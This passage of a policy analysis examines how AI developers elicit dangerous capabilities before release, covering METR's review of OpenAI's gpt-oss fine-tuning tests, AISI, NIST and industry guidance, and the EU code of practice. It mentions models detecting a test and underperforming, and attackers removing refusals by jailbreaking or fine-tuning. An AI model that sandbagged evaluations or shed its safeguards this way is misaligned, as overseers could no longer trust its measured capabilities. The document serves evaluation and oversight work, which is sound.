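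METR asked OpenAI to check ProtocolQA for errors. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also created TroubleshootingBench from protocols that experts had used in their own laboratories and that nobody could find online, which reduced the chance that models had already seen the answers.

METR recommended making the training data more like ProtocolQA. In response, OpenAI had o3 insert mistakes into real laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. Taylor and colleagues' results with Oak support METR's recommendation. But the mistakes o3 invents may differ from those scientists make in the lab, so the training data could partly explain the remaining gap between gpt-oss and the experts.

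Another recommendation was to plot how biology and hacking scores changed with more computation at run time. METR counted this as done, although it noted a plot for only one evaluation. The paper also plots hacking scores against the number of attempts. But most of the biology tests have no such plot, so readers can't tell whether those scores had levelled off.

METR also asked what computing power, expertise and data OpenAI assumed attackers with few resources would have. OpenAI answered with the description of its assumed attacker. That attacker is not short of resources, but the description makes OpenAI's assumptions public.

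The fifth urgent recommendation was to separate refusals from lack of ability. OpenAI published results for a version trained only to stop refusing, so readers can compare it with the released model and the fully trained one. On the long biology questions, the comparison shows whether a model scored zero because it refused or because it lacked the knowledge.

Finally, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High", and asked it to explain those criteria and why it included ProtocolQA. OpenAI explained that ProtocolQA measured the ability to detect errors, which its other tests did not measure, but it did not publish the criteria.

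### Counting the recommendations

METR gives these totals for its own recommendations:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

METR also reports that OpenAI said in the model card that it had incorporated nine of the 17 recommendations. The extra one is probably the recommendation about criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR considers only partly addressed and leaves out of its count of eight.

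In the main text of the card, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the outside reviewers, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. These totals don't fit METR's count of 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, because the other reviewers would then have made only five recommendations but six urgent ones. OpenAI and METR must have grouped or labelled some recommendations differently.

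The discrepancy is small, and OpenAI clearly took most of the elicitation advice. The advice it rejected is harder to judge, because OpenAI publicly explains why for only three of the 11 recommendations it did not act on. OpenAI gave METR its reasons for rejecting METR's own recommendations, but METR doesn't publish them.

### The thresholds OpenAI did not share

When METR first asked how OpenAI decides that a model is "High", the company said it uses "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and more. METR asked again after the paper came out, and OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds it had set before the tests. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

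The two answers are compatible because OpenAI's framework lets staff combine test scores with a broader judgement. But if that judgement can override a threshold, registering the threshold in advance constrains the company less than it seems to.

OpenAI names 36.4% as an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, because four-fifths of the experts scored no higher than that. It also says that ProtocolQA is a required part of the assessment. But it doesn't say how many tests a model has to pass, and it doesn't always say which group of experts the model has to beat.

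Those choices could change the verdict. On the tacit knowledge test, every model that OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%, so whether they all pass or all fail depends on the baseline. The meaning of ProtocolQA's 54% baseline is unclear, because Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th-percentile expert's score and OpenAI's card calls it the expert consensus.

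The rule for combining test results matters just as much. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds, but OpenAI declined because this would leave a major gap. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests in use at the time. ProtocolQA alone therefore kept o3 below "High" if a model had to pass all four tests, but o3 had already reached "High" if three were enough. OpenAI presumably has a rule that explains its decision about o3, but outsiders can't check whether it applied the same rule to gpt-oss.

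They also can't tell whether a better scaffold might have changed the conclusion, because they don't know how far below the threshold the fine-tuned model scored.

Companies have reason to be careful about fixed thresholds because tests change. TroubleshootingBench was new in this exercise, so OpenAI couldn't have published a threshold for it long in advance. METR accepts this difficulty. Ideally, it would like developers to publish thresholds that stay the same from one model to the next, but it suggests a compromise in which they update thresholds regularly and show them to the public or outside reviewers before using them. Keeping thresholds secret is harder to justify, because they don't reveal the test questions. METR had also already signed a nondisclosure agreement, so OpenAI could have shown it the numbers without publishing them.

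METR's review is good evidence that OpenAI used a serious method and improved it after criticism. It can't show that the fine-tuned model was below "High", because METR did not know where the threshold was. Wallace and colleagues later published the research paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, concluding that the net new harm from the release is limited. Publication there is some evidence that the research is sound, but conference reviewers don't decide whether a company has applied its own safety framework correctly.

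Because the gpt-oss weights are public, outsiders can challenge the result in a way they couldn't with a closed model. A team with enough money and skill could fine-tune gpt-oss and see whether it gets much higher scores than OpenAI did. The team would have to build its own training set-up, because OpenAI kept its fine-tuned versions, its training system and some of its data private. A much higher score would show that OpenAI had left a large elicitation gap, but without the threshold, it might not show that OpenAI had made the wrong decision.

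### Whether other developers repeated the exercise

There is little sign, at least up to early 2026, that other developers did the same. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests. They examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025, from companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft. Only OpenAI's documentation mentioned testing the effects of tampering with the weights.

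Casper and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the other developers did no such tests. Some of the models, such as DeepSeek-R1, came out before gpt-oss, so their developers could not have followed OpenAI's example. The survey doesn't cover models released later in 2026. Cost may be part of the explanation, because few developers have OpenAI's training infrastructure or would want to spend a seven-figure sum attacking their own model.

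Developers who want to repeat the exercise have no agreed procedure to follow. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure an attack's effort in different units, including training steps, tokens and computation, so two developers could both report that their models resisted fine-tuning and mean very different things. An attacker can also alter a model by merging it with another model or removing parts of the network, and OpenAI's exercise covered neither method. Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests, developers will miss dangers or add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation.

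At least one other developer, the Chinese company Z.AI, now accepts that open weights call for stricter testing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Z.AI and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation. They argue that evaluations before an open release should trigger precautions at lower levels of capability, because the developer loses control of the model afterwards. They also say that standards for managing these risks are urgently needed. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was one of the nine model families for which Casper and colleagues found no mention of tampering tests, so the company's future model reports will show whether its practice has changed.

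## Guidance from government institutes and industry

Since METR released its 2024 guidelines, governments and companies have published several documents that can help a developer repeat OpenAI's exercise or run a similar test on a closed model. These documents give a lot of good advice about running experiments but less about how hard a tester should try, and following them is voluntary.

### The UK checklist

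AISI began by standardising how its own researchers run elicitation experiments in areas including cyber, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months on this and wrote a checklist of best practices.

The checklist tells researchers to establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. A baseline is the model's score before the tester adds the technique under study. If a model scores 60% with a new scaffold, the tester needs the baseline to know whether the scaffold added 30 points or none. A pilot study is a small trial, which can reveal a broken tool before the tester spends the budget on the main experiment.

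The checklist also covers data leakage, where information about the test tasks gets into the work of improving the model's performance. AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones. An example shows why both practices matter. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 25 tasks, and with every prompt the model has a 50% chance of solving each task. By luck alone, the best prompt will score around 69%. A tester who reports only that prompt's score overstates the model's ability by about 19 percentage points, and readers can't tell. The same prompt's expected score on new tasks of the same kind would be 50%.

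For prompts and scaffolds, the checklist covers fixing egregious failures, using external tools appropriately, and exhausting the prompting techniques that could improve performance. The last requirement is demanding, but AISI's summary gives no test for when a researcher has met it. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the craft as evolving norms, which a working group coordinates. This probably works well inside one institute, where colleagues can ask each other, but an outsider would struggle to judge whether a tester had followed a norm that was still changing.

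AISI also uses these experiments to model attackers, who differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computation. Scoring a model on the best of 100 answers might be about right for an expert, but it would overstate what a novice gets from the model, since a novice may not recognise the answer that works.

AISI's summary lists five kinds of elicitation technique: prompts that encourage strategic thinking, external tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of models that criticise each other's work. It doesn't list fine-tuning, although AISI defines elicitation broadly enough to include it. This may be because AISI often lacks the access to fine-tune the models it tests.

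AISI admits that current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. These problems also limit what a checklist can do. Because the best prompt for one model may be a bad one for the next, a checklist can require researchers to search for a good prompt and record the search, but it can't specify which prompt to use.

### The international network's version

The clearest sign that anyone outside AISI uses its checklist is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network brings together government bodies from ten members, including the US, the EU, Japan and the UK, so AISI had a hand in this adoption. Members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025, and *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus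 Areas* (2026), by the US standards agency NIST, describes the result as a preliminary consensus. The Network published its full document in July 2026 for outside evaluators who run existing tests.

The Network refers readers to AISI's protocol for more detail on splitting a test into three sets of questions. The tester explores two to five questions by hand, uses 70–80% of the questions to tune prompts and settings, and keeps the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The Network considers tuning on the final set one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

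The split makes the final score less precise. ProtocolQA, the test of laboratory protocols in OpenAI's gpt-oss exercise, has 108 questions. A tester who kept a quarter of them for the final score would have 27, and a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way, twice the margin with all 108. Asking each question several times wouldn't remove the uncertainty from having so few questions. OpenAI avoided splitting the test by making separate training questions, which takes more work. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more.

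The Network also suggests comparing results from the small exploratory set with published scores to check that a provider isn't serving a degraded version of the model. This check is weak with so few questions. If a fault lowered a model's success rate from 60% to 40%, the model would still answer at least three out of five questions correctly about a third of the time.

The Network's advice on records is more useful. It says testers should write down what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, including settings they tried and discarded. They should also report how much reasoning effort they allowed and whether the model's safeguards were on, with a justification. A reader could then see that a low score came from a model that was refusing. But the Network doesn't tell testers to turn the safeguards off.

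It also leaves fine-tuning out of its section on elicitation and doesn't specify how much elicitation is enough, saying only that testers should elicit a model's abilities "to a relevant level", which isn't always the upper limit. The Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice and which steps a tester with little money should take first.

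The document does not cover much of the testing for severe harm, because the Network, a group of government institutes, excludes red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of agents that use tools over many steps. For agents, the Network was still recommending METR's example protocol, among other sources, in July 2026, more than two years after METR published it as version 0.1.

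The Network builds most heavily on AI 800-2, a draft that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in January 2026 as preliminary, voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until the end of March and asked which practices were established and which were only emerging. The Network still linked to this first draft of AI 800-2 in July, which suggests that NIST had not finished the final version.

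AI 800-2 calls elicitation "performance optimisation", and the Network takes three principles from it for designing a test: comparability, external validity (how well test conditions reflect real use) and cost control. These can conflict with strong elicitation. For example, a prompt given to two models to make their results comparable may suit only one of them. The Network's solution is to score all answers the same way but allow different prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Cost control is harder to reconcile with strong elicitation, because extra elicitation nearly always costs more.

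### Matching the attacker's effort

NIST's earlier draft AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), deals more directly with dangerous abilities. It recommends that developers maximise a model's test performance by adjusting prompts and scaffolds, fine-tuning the model, or using other means. If an attacker could put more effort or resources into this than the testers did, the draft recommends that developers account for the gap when they interpret the results.

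Nobody can prove that they have maximised a model's performance, and the "or" makes it unclear whether a tester who has improved the prompts also needs to fine-tune. The advice about the gap is easier to use. Suppose two engineers spent two weeks on elicitation (four person-weeks), while the attacker in the threat model has ten engineers for six months (about 260 person-weeks). The developer would have to explain why a low score still supports release when the attacker could put in 65 times as much work. NIST doesn't say how to estimate how much that extra work would raise the score, but it suggests considering a margin of safety, which should be larger for more severe or less certain risks.

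NIST also advises developers to write down who might misuse a model, and how, before they train it. This makes it harder to choose a conveniently weak attacker after seeing the score. But NIST acknowledges that an organisation may still be unable to simulate an attacker's time, resources or expertise.

Another recommendation could undermine the advice to maximise performance. It allows developers to use automated tests that need few resources to show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and to move on to more intensive tests if the results are inconclusive or suggest a risk. If the initial test involves little elicitation, a low score could end the investigation before anyone fine-tunes the model. The advice to maximise performance presumably applies to initial tests too, but following it could make them resource-intensive.

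AI 800-1 is voluntary, and NIST presents its practices as examples that organisations can apply as they see fit or replace with alternatives. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 until March 15, 2025, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

Leading developers take a similar view through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes emerging practices across the field, based mainly on what the Forum's members do. According to the Forum, elicitation is sufficient when it matches what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, given their resources and available alternatives. Sophisticated attackers may be able to remove a model's safety restrictions, while less skilled ones rely on common tools and known ways around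 refusals.

The Forum considers it good practice to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, "potentially including additional fine-tuning for capabilities of concern". It reasons that even attackers with fairly few resources can get past refusals by jailbreaking or basic fine-tuning. This guidance goes further than AISI's summary or the Network's document, though the word "potentially" makes the extra training optional.

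The Forum also suggests that test results should be valid only for a limited time, since outsiders often find better prompts and tools soon after a release. Unlike a fixed safety margin, this doesn't require the developer to predict how much elicitation will improve. It is less useful for open weights, which a developer can't take back if a later test goes badly.

The Forum says that when a model is only slightly better than the last one, it may be possible to estimate the gains from elicitation using earlier assessments. Suppose a new model solves 47 of 100 cyber tasks with tools, and the threshold is 50. If fine-tuning added two points to the previous model's score, the estimate for the new model is 49, which is below the threshold. But if fine-tuning would add 18 points to the new model's score, the true figure is 65, well above it. The shortcut saves money, but it assumes that gains carry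 over from one model to the next, and in AISI's experience elicitation methods often don't.

A developer can also compare a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. The Forum recommends using the same prompting techniques on both and checking that refusals haven't lowered the scores. But if testers under-elicited the older model when they first judged it safe, their judgment of the new model may also be wrong.

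The Forum says any method that rigorously connects the evidence to a conclusion about safety "may be equally valid", and it doesn't present its own methods as requirements. This leaves room for better methods, but also lets each developer argue that its own method is good enough.

### Formal standards

NIST has started work on a formal standard for AI testing, but it would not specify an elicitation procedure. NIST's *Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* (2025) outlines a text that the agency plans to give to INCITS/AI, the committee representing the US in the AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. INCITS/AI would have to propose the project, and the subcommittee would have to accept it and agree on the wording. NIST would then have no more influence than an ordinary contributor.

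NIST proposes common definitions and a framework for choosing suitable tests. It thinks the field is moving too fast for a specific or technical standard, so it would leave most individual methods to an appendix.

NIST's proposed definitions of testing and evaluation show why elicitation is hard to standardise. Testing would be a strictly specified measurement that follows a repeatable procedure, while evaluation would be a broader judgement against criteria using a documented method. Elicitation, as testers now do it, is closer to evaluation. METR's guidelines, for example, allow more than one score for the same runs, so the procedure isn't repeatable in the way NIST's definition of testing requires.

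NIST's newer projects don't settle the question either. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) introduces a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own objectives, with comments due by October 6, 2026. A customised assessment may suit that organisation, but it gives two developers no common requirement to meet. NIST (2026) has also launched a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data with common metrics and scoring. Hidden data make it much harder to tune a model on the test questions, but they don't determine how much prompting or training a developer should do before the test.

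In AI, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have so far worked mainly on standards for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, which has separate rules for general-purpose models.

### Whether a tester could fail to conform

Standards bodies normally write "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The Network's document almost always uses "should", often qualified by "where possible". A critic could still identify some departures from the advice in each text.

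| Text | How hard to try | Fine-tuning | A lapse an outsider could point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's checklist | Exhaust useful prompting techniques | Not among the techniques in the summary | No baseline, or unreported negative results |
| NIST's AI 800-1 | Maximise performance and account for any gap with attackers | One of several means | No written account of likely attackers |
| Frontier Model Forum's report | Match realistic adversaries | A possible addition | Testing only a version that refuses |
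| The Network's document | Reach a level relevant to the test's purpose | Not in the section on elicitation | Taking the final score from the tuning set |

In the original example of the 100 cyber tasks, a developer that kept the weights private and never tried fine-tuning could report the score of 38, below the threshold of 50, and claim to have followed all four texts. It could tell a critic who cited AI 800-1 that fine-tuning was one option among several, and one who cited the Forum that realistic attackers couldn't train the model. The critic would find little to cite in AISI's summary or the Network's section on elicitation.

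None of these texts gives an outsider a clear way to prove that a tester stopped eliciting too early. An outsider could much more easily show from the records that a tester had tuned prompts on the same questions that produced the final score. But that mistake tends to make a model look more capable than it is, which in a safety test is usually less dangerous than stopping too early.

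## The European Union's code of practice

AISI's checklist and NIST's drafts are voluntary, but European Union law requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate those models. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The article covers models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their unusually strong abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

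The law therefore assumes that standardised protocols exist, but none exist for elicitation. Developers have to look elsewhere to find out what they must do.

### How the code relates to the law

The most detailed account is the EU's code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, published the code on 10 July 2025. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that three weeks later the Commission issued an opinion that the code meets the AI Act's requirements.

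Signing the code is voluntary. For companies that sign, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on elicitation. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Meta are not on the list. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) confirms that Meta has not signed.

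How much legal protection a signatory gets is less clear. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that the code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume that a company that follows the code also complies with the Act. But the code's objectives include a warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In EU law, CSET's phrase normally describes the effect of a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A signatory that follows the code has a strong argument that it complies with the Act, but the Commission could still disagree.

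CSET gives the threshold for systemic risk as 10²⁵ operations of training compute, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b may fall below it. Training took 2.1 million H100-hours. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the chip's maximum at the precision developers commonly use, the total is 2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵, or roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴. Real training runs are well below the maximum, which would lower the total, but this estimate leaves out any computation OpenAI used to produce training data. So the Act may not have required OpenAI's fine-tuning exercise.

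### Requirements and examples in Appendix 3

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains ten commitments and four appendices. Appendix 3 covers evaluations and applies to the full risk assessment that a developer must complete at least before putting a model on the EU market. The lighter checks that developers run earlier don't have to follow it, so a company could use a new model internally for months before testing it to this standard.

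The appendix mixes firm commitments with examples and conditional terms:

| Subject | What signatories commit to | What is only an example or a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | At least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises under-elicitation and deception by the model | More run-time computation, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompting |
| Misusers | Match the elicitation abilities of those relevant to the risk | No examples |
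| Expected use | Match the context in which people will use the model | Equivalent scaffolds or tools |
| Staff | Combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk | A PhD, a published evaluation method or three years' relevant work |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests | At least 20 business days |
| Access | Adequate for the tests | The model's internal signals, its written reasoning and a helpful-only version, "as appropriate" |
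| Computing | Adequate for long runs and repeated runs | No figure |
| Outside evaluators | Use them unless an exemption applies | A public call open for 20 business days, as a way to search for them |

Fine-tuning is only an example, because it follows "such as". The drafters probably chose that wording deliberately, since their glossary defines "including" to mean that whatever follows is the minimum a signatory must do. If they had written "including fine-tuning", every signatory would have had to fine-tune.

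A developer may still have to fine-tune if it plans to publish a model's weights. The relevant misusers could then train the model, so the developer has to match what they could do. This requirement is close to what OpenAI promised in April 2025. Matching misusers is the minimum, and a signatory must also minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception, which, as defined in the glossary, includes a model detecting a test and underperforming.

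In the hypothetical case of the 100 cyber tasks, a developer that keeps its weights private could say that its score of 38 matches what outsiders can do with tools. A critic could reply that modest fine-tuning raises the score to 56, so the developer did not minimise under-elicitation. The developer might answer that the code also calls for measures proportionate to the risk, and that no realistic misuser could do this fine-tuning. The critic's reading fits the text better, because the duty to minimise deception applies even if no outsider can train the model. But no public ruling has settled the point.

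The clause on expected use helps with AI self-improvement, the category that OpenAI's rule about attackers fits badly. Under the code, "use" includes use by the developer itself, so a company whose researchers will run a model inside an elaborate internal scaffold has to test it in something equivalent. The clause mentions scaffolds and tools but not training, so it is debatable whether the testers must also train the model as the company's own researchers could.

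The code doesn't specify how skilled or well funded the misusers are. Developers write their own risk scenarios, so each one chooses the attacker its testing has to match. The code is much more precise about security, where signatories have to protect their model weights against outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar description for elicitation would have let the Commission compare a tester's effort with an attacker's.

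Appendix 3 also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The glossary gives examples of how to show this, including keeping test data out of training, repeating tests under different conditions, and sharing the elicitation techniques with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A developer could rely on other evidence instead.

Outside the appendix, the code requires developers to apply a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. This goes further than OpenAI's 2025 framework, which AI Lab Watch criticised for lacking such a buffer. The code doesn't set the margin's size, but developers must describe the margin to the AI Office.

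### Time and resources for evaluators

The code describes twenty business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. That is four weeks, about the month METR allowed in its protocol and at least roughly twice the time METR had with o1-preview. A developer that allowed ten days wouldn't automatically break its commitment, but would have to explain why ten days were enough for competent work.

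Evaluation teams must also have engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. The code doesn't specify how to score these failures when the tester runs out of time, so two testers could still get very different scores from the same runs.

Under the condition on access, developers provide a helpful-only model only "if it exists", so a company that never made one could instead offer its version with the fewest safeguards. But a developer that declined to remove refusals might struggle to claim that it had minimised under-elicitation. "Adequate access" could also require the ability to fine-tune if the test calls for it, though the code doesn't list fine-tuning among the types of access.

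### When outside evaluators are optional

A signatory must have both its own staff and qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. The outsiders follow the same appendix, so they must meet the same level of elicitation, and the signatory must give them adequate time, information and computing power. The signatory can't store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario, and the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known differences in design or ability that would materially raise it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*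 (2025) describes such a model as one "already proven comparably safe". That is stronger than the code's wording, under which the developer makes the judgement itself. (The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.)

Two models with equal scores on a quick benchmark may still differ under stronger elicitation. Suppose the old and new models both solve 38 tasks with tools, but fine-tuning would raise the old one to 42 and the new one to 56. The code requires developers to run these benchmarks under its general rules for evaluations, so a careful developer should find the difference. But a developer that reads "light-weight" as permission for light elicitation could miss it, and no outsider would then test the new model.

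The reference model may have been poorly tested. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's assessment. The developer must know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, but if nobody elicited the model properly, the developer will have few such grounds.

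The other exemption applies if the developer searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The missing test therefore has at least some effect on the decision, though the code doesn't specify how much. METR's unfinished work on o1-preview seems to have had no such effect.

An evaluator must also have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but it isn't clear when payment for testing becomes dependence. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office invited experts in June 2026 to an online workshop, tentatively planned for 15 July, on this question and on evaluators' qualifications.

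### What "state of the art" does without a standard

The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best at the time.

A signatory therefore can't defend weak elicitation by pointing out that its competitors do the same, because it promised to do more than common practice. OpenAI told its critics that it followed best practices and that no standard required fine-tuning. That reply would not be enough under the code.

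The test also changes as research advances. Anthropic gave up its numerical requirements partly because methods go out of date, and a duty to use the state of the art avoids that problem. A developer must update its report to the AI Office if better evaluation methods undermine its case for release. It generally also has to provide an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months.

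The state of the art on a given day is much harder to identify. The experiments with planted abilities don't establish one best method, since fine-tuning recovered the abilities in some cases and failed in others. A company may also keep its best methods secret, in which case a regulator can hardly expect a competitor to use them.

Cost makes the definition even harder to apply. Suppose one developer fine-tunes on 200 demonstrations and limits each run to two million tokens, while another allows 100 million tokens but does no fine-tuning. Each can cite research to support its choice. The glossary doesn't rank the two approaches or clarify whether the "forefront" means doing both, whatever the expense. The code also allows a developer to use a different method if it can show an equal or better safety outcome.

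In practice, the developer is the first to decide what counts as best practice or state of the art. It must keep a written justification for any method it relies on as such and show it to the AI Office on request. In a dispute, the developer therefore has to explain why it stopped where it did, whereas under the voluntary guidance a critic has to prove that it stopped too early.

If the AI Office rejects the explanation, the Commission can act under the law, and the developer can challenge its decision in the EU's courts. The Commission can also take advice from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The panel's remit includes evaluation methods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. So officials and judges would decide case by case what "state of the art" means, unless someone writes a standard first.

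Signatories send the AI Office full reports, which must describe the evaluation results, how testers elicited the model, and how the risks with safeguards compare with those when the model is fully elicited. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. CSET criticises this limit because it reduces outside scrutiny.

They must also include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would show at least one refusal about 83% of the time if refusals spoiled 30% of the runs in a test, but only about 41% of the time if they spoiled 10%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would probably need to whenever a score is close to a threshold.

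### What eight developers disclosed

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared public information about one model from each of eight developers with the code's elicitation clause. Three developers reported methods:

| Developer and model | Attempts and computation | Scaffolds, tools and prompts | Changes through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in cyber tests; five attempts in a virology test | Scaffolds and tools in cyber tests; tools and revised prompts in weapons tests | Helpful-only versions in weapons tests |
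| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts at cyber tasks; several runs on self-improvement tests | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolds and prompts "where relevant" | Custom training, such as helpful-only versions, "where relevant" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; varied run lengths in machine learning tests | Scaffolds in several areas; tools in cyber tests; prompt engineering in weapons and cyber tests | None listed |

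For Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the entry is "Not Mentioned".

The comparison doesn't record clear task-specific fine-tuning for any of the eight models. OpenAI's "custom training" might include some, but its system card disclosed the methods used without specifying which tests used each one. Readers therefore can't tell whether a low biology score came from a model trained for the task, a helpful-only version, or something else.

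More usefully, Google DeepMind's entry specifies that its machine learning tests used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, so readers can see how the testers divided a roughly fixed amount of time. But an outsider would need the same kind of information about every dangerous ability to judge how hard Google tried to elicit them.

A developer with a missing entry may still have done elicitation. The institute could compare only what companies made public, whereas signatories to the code send the details to the AI Office. Four of the five developers with missing entries aren't signatories, and DeepSeek released R1 months before the code existed. The fifth, xAI, signed the chapter that contains the clause.

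The comparison is also nearly a year old, and there appears to be no newer edition. It is now most useful as a baseline for the companies' next public reports. If those are just as vague about fine-tuning, the code has not yet made this part of their testing more visible to the public, regardless of what the companies tell the AI Office.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. For models that were already on the market when the rules took effect, enforcement can begin in August 2027. The AI Office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market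 access*, 2026). The percentage is the larger amount for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

The AI Office took the first formal step within weeks, sending its first requests for information to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler was well placed to know, because his firm represents such companies in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but that is probably wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on the 26th.

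One set of requests concerned security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients of the first set. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission did not send that set to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

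Questions about external evaluations could easily lead to questions about elicitation, but the public accounts don't mention questions about elicitation. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) notes that the requests are only a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, which would let it directly test a claim that further fine-tuning would make no difference.

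On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would be a drastic response to a dispute about elicitation, and it would have little effect on open-weight models.

Companies and officials also discuss the code in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to help everyone apply the text in the same way. The taskforce would be a natural place to agree on what state-of-the-art elicitation includes. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* doesn't mention elicitation in its account of the 17 July 2026 meeting, where participants discussed monitoring after release, copyright, and clauses that let a company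 relax its precautions if a competitor releases an unsafe system.

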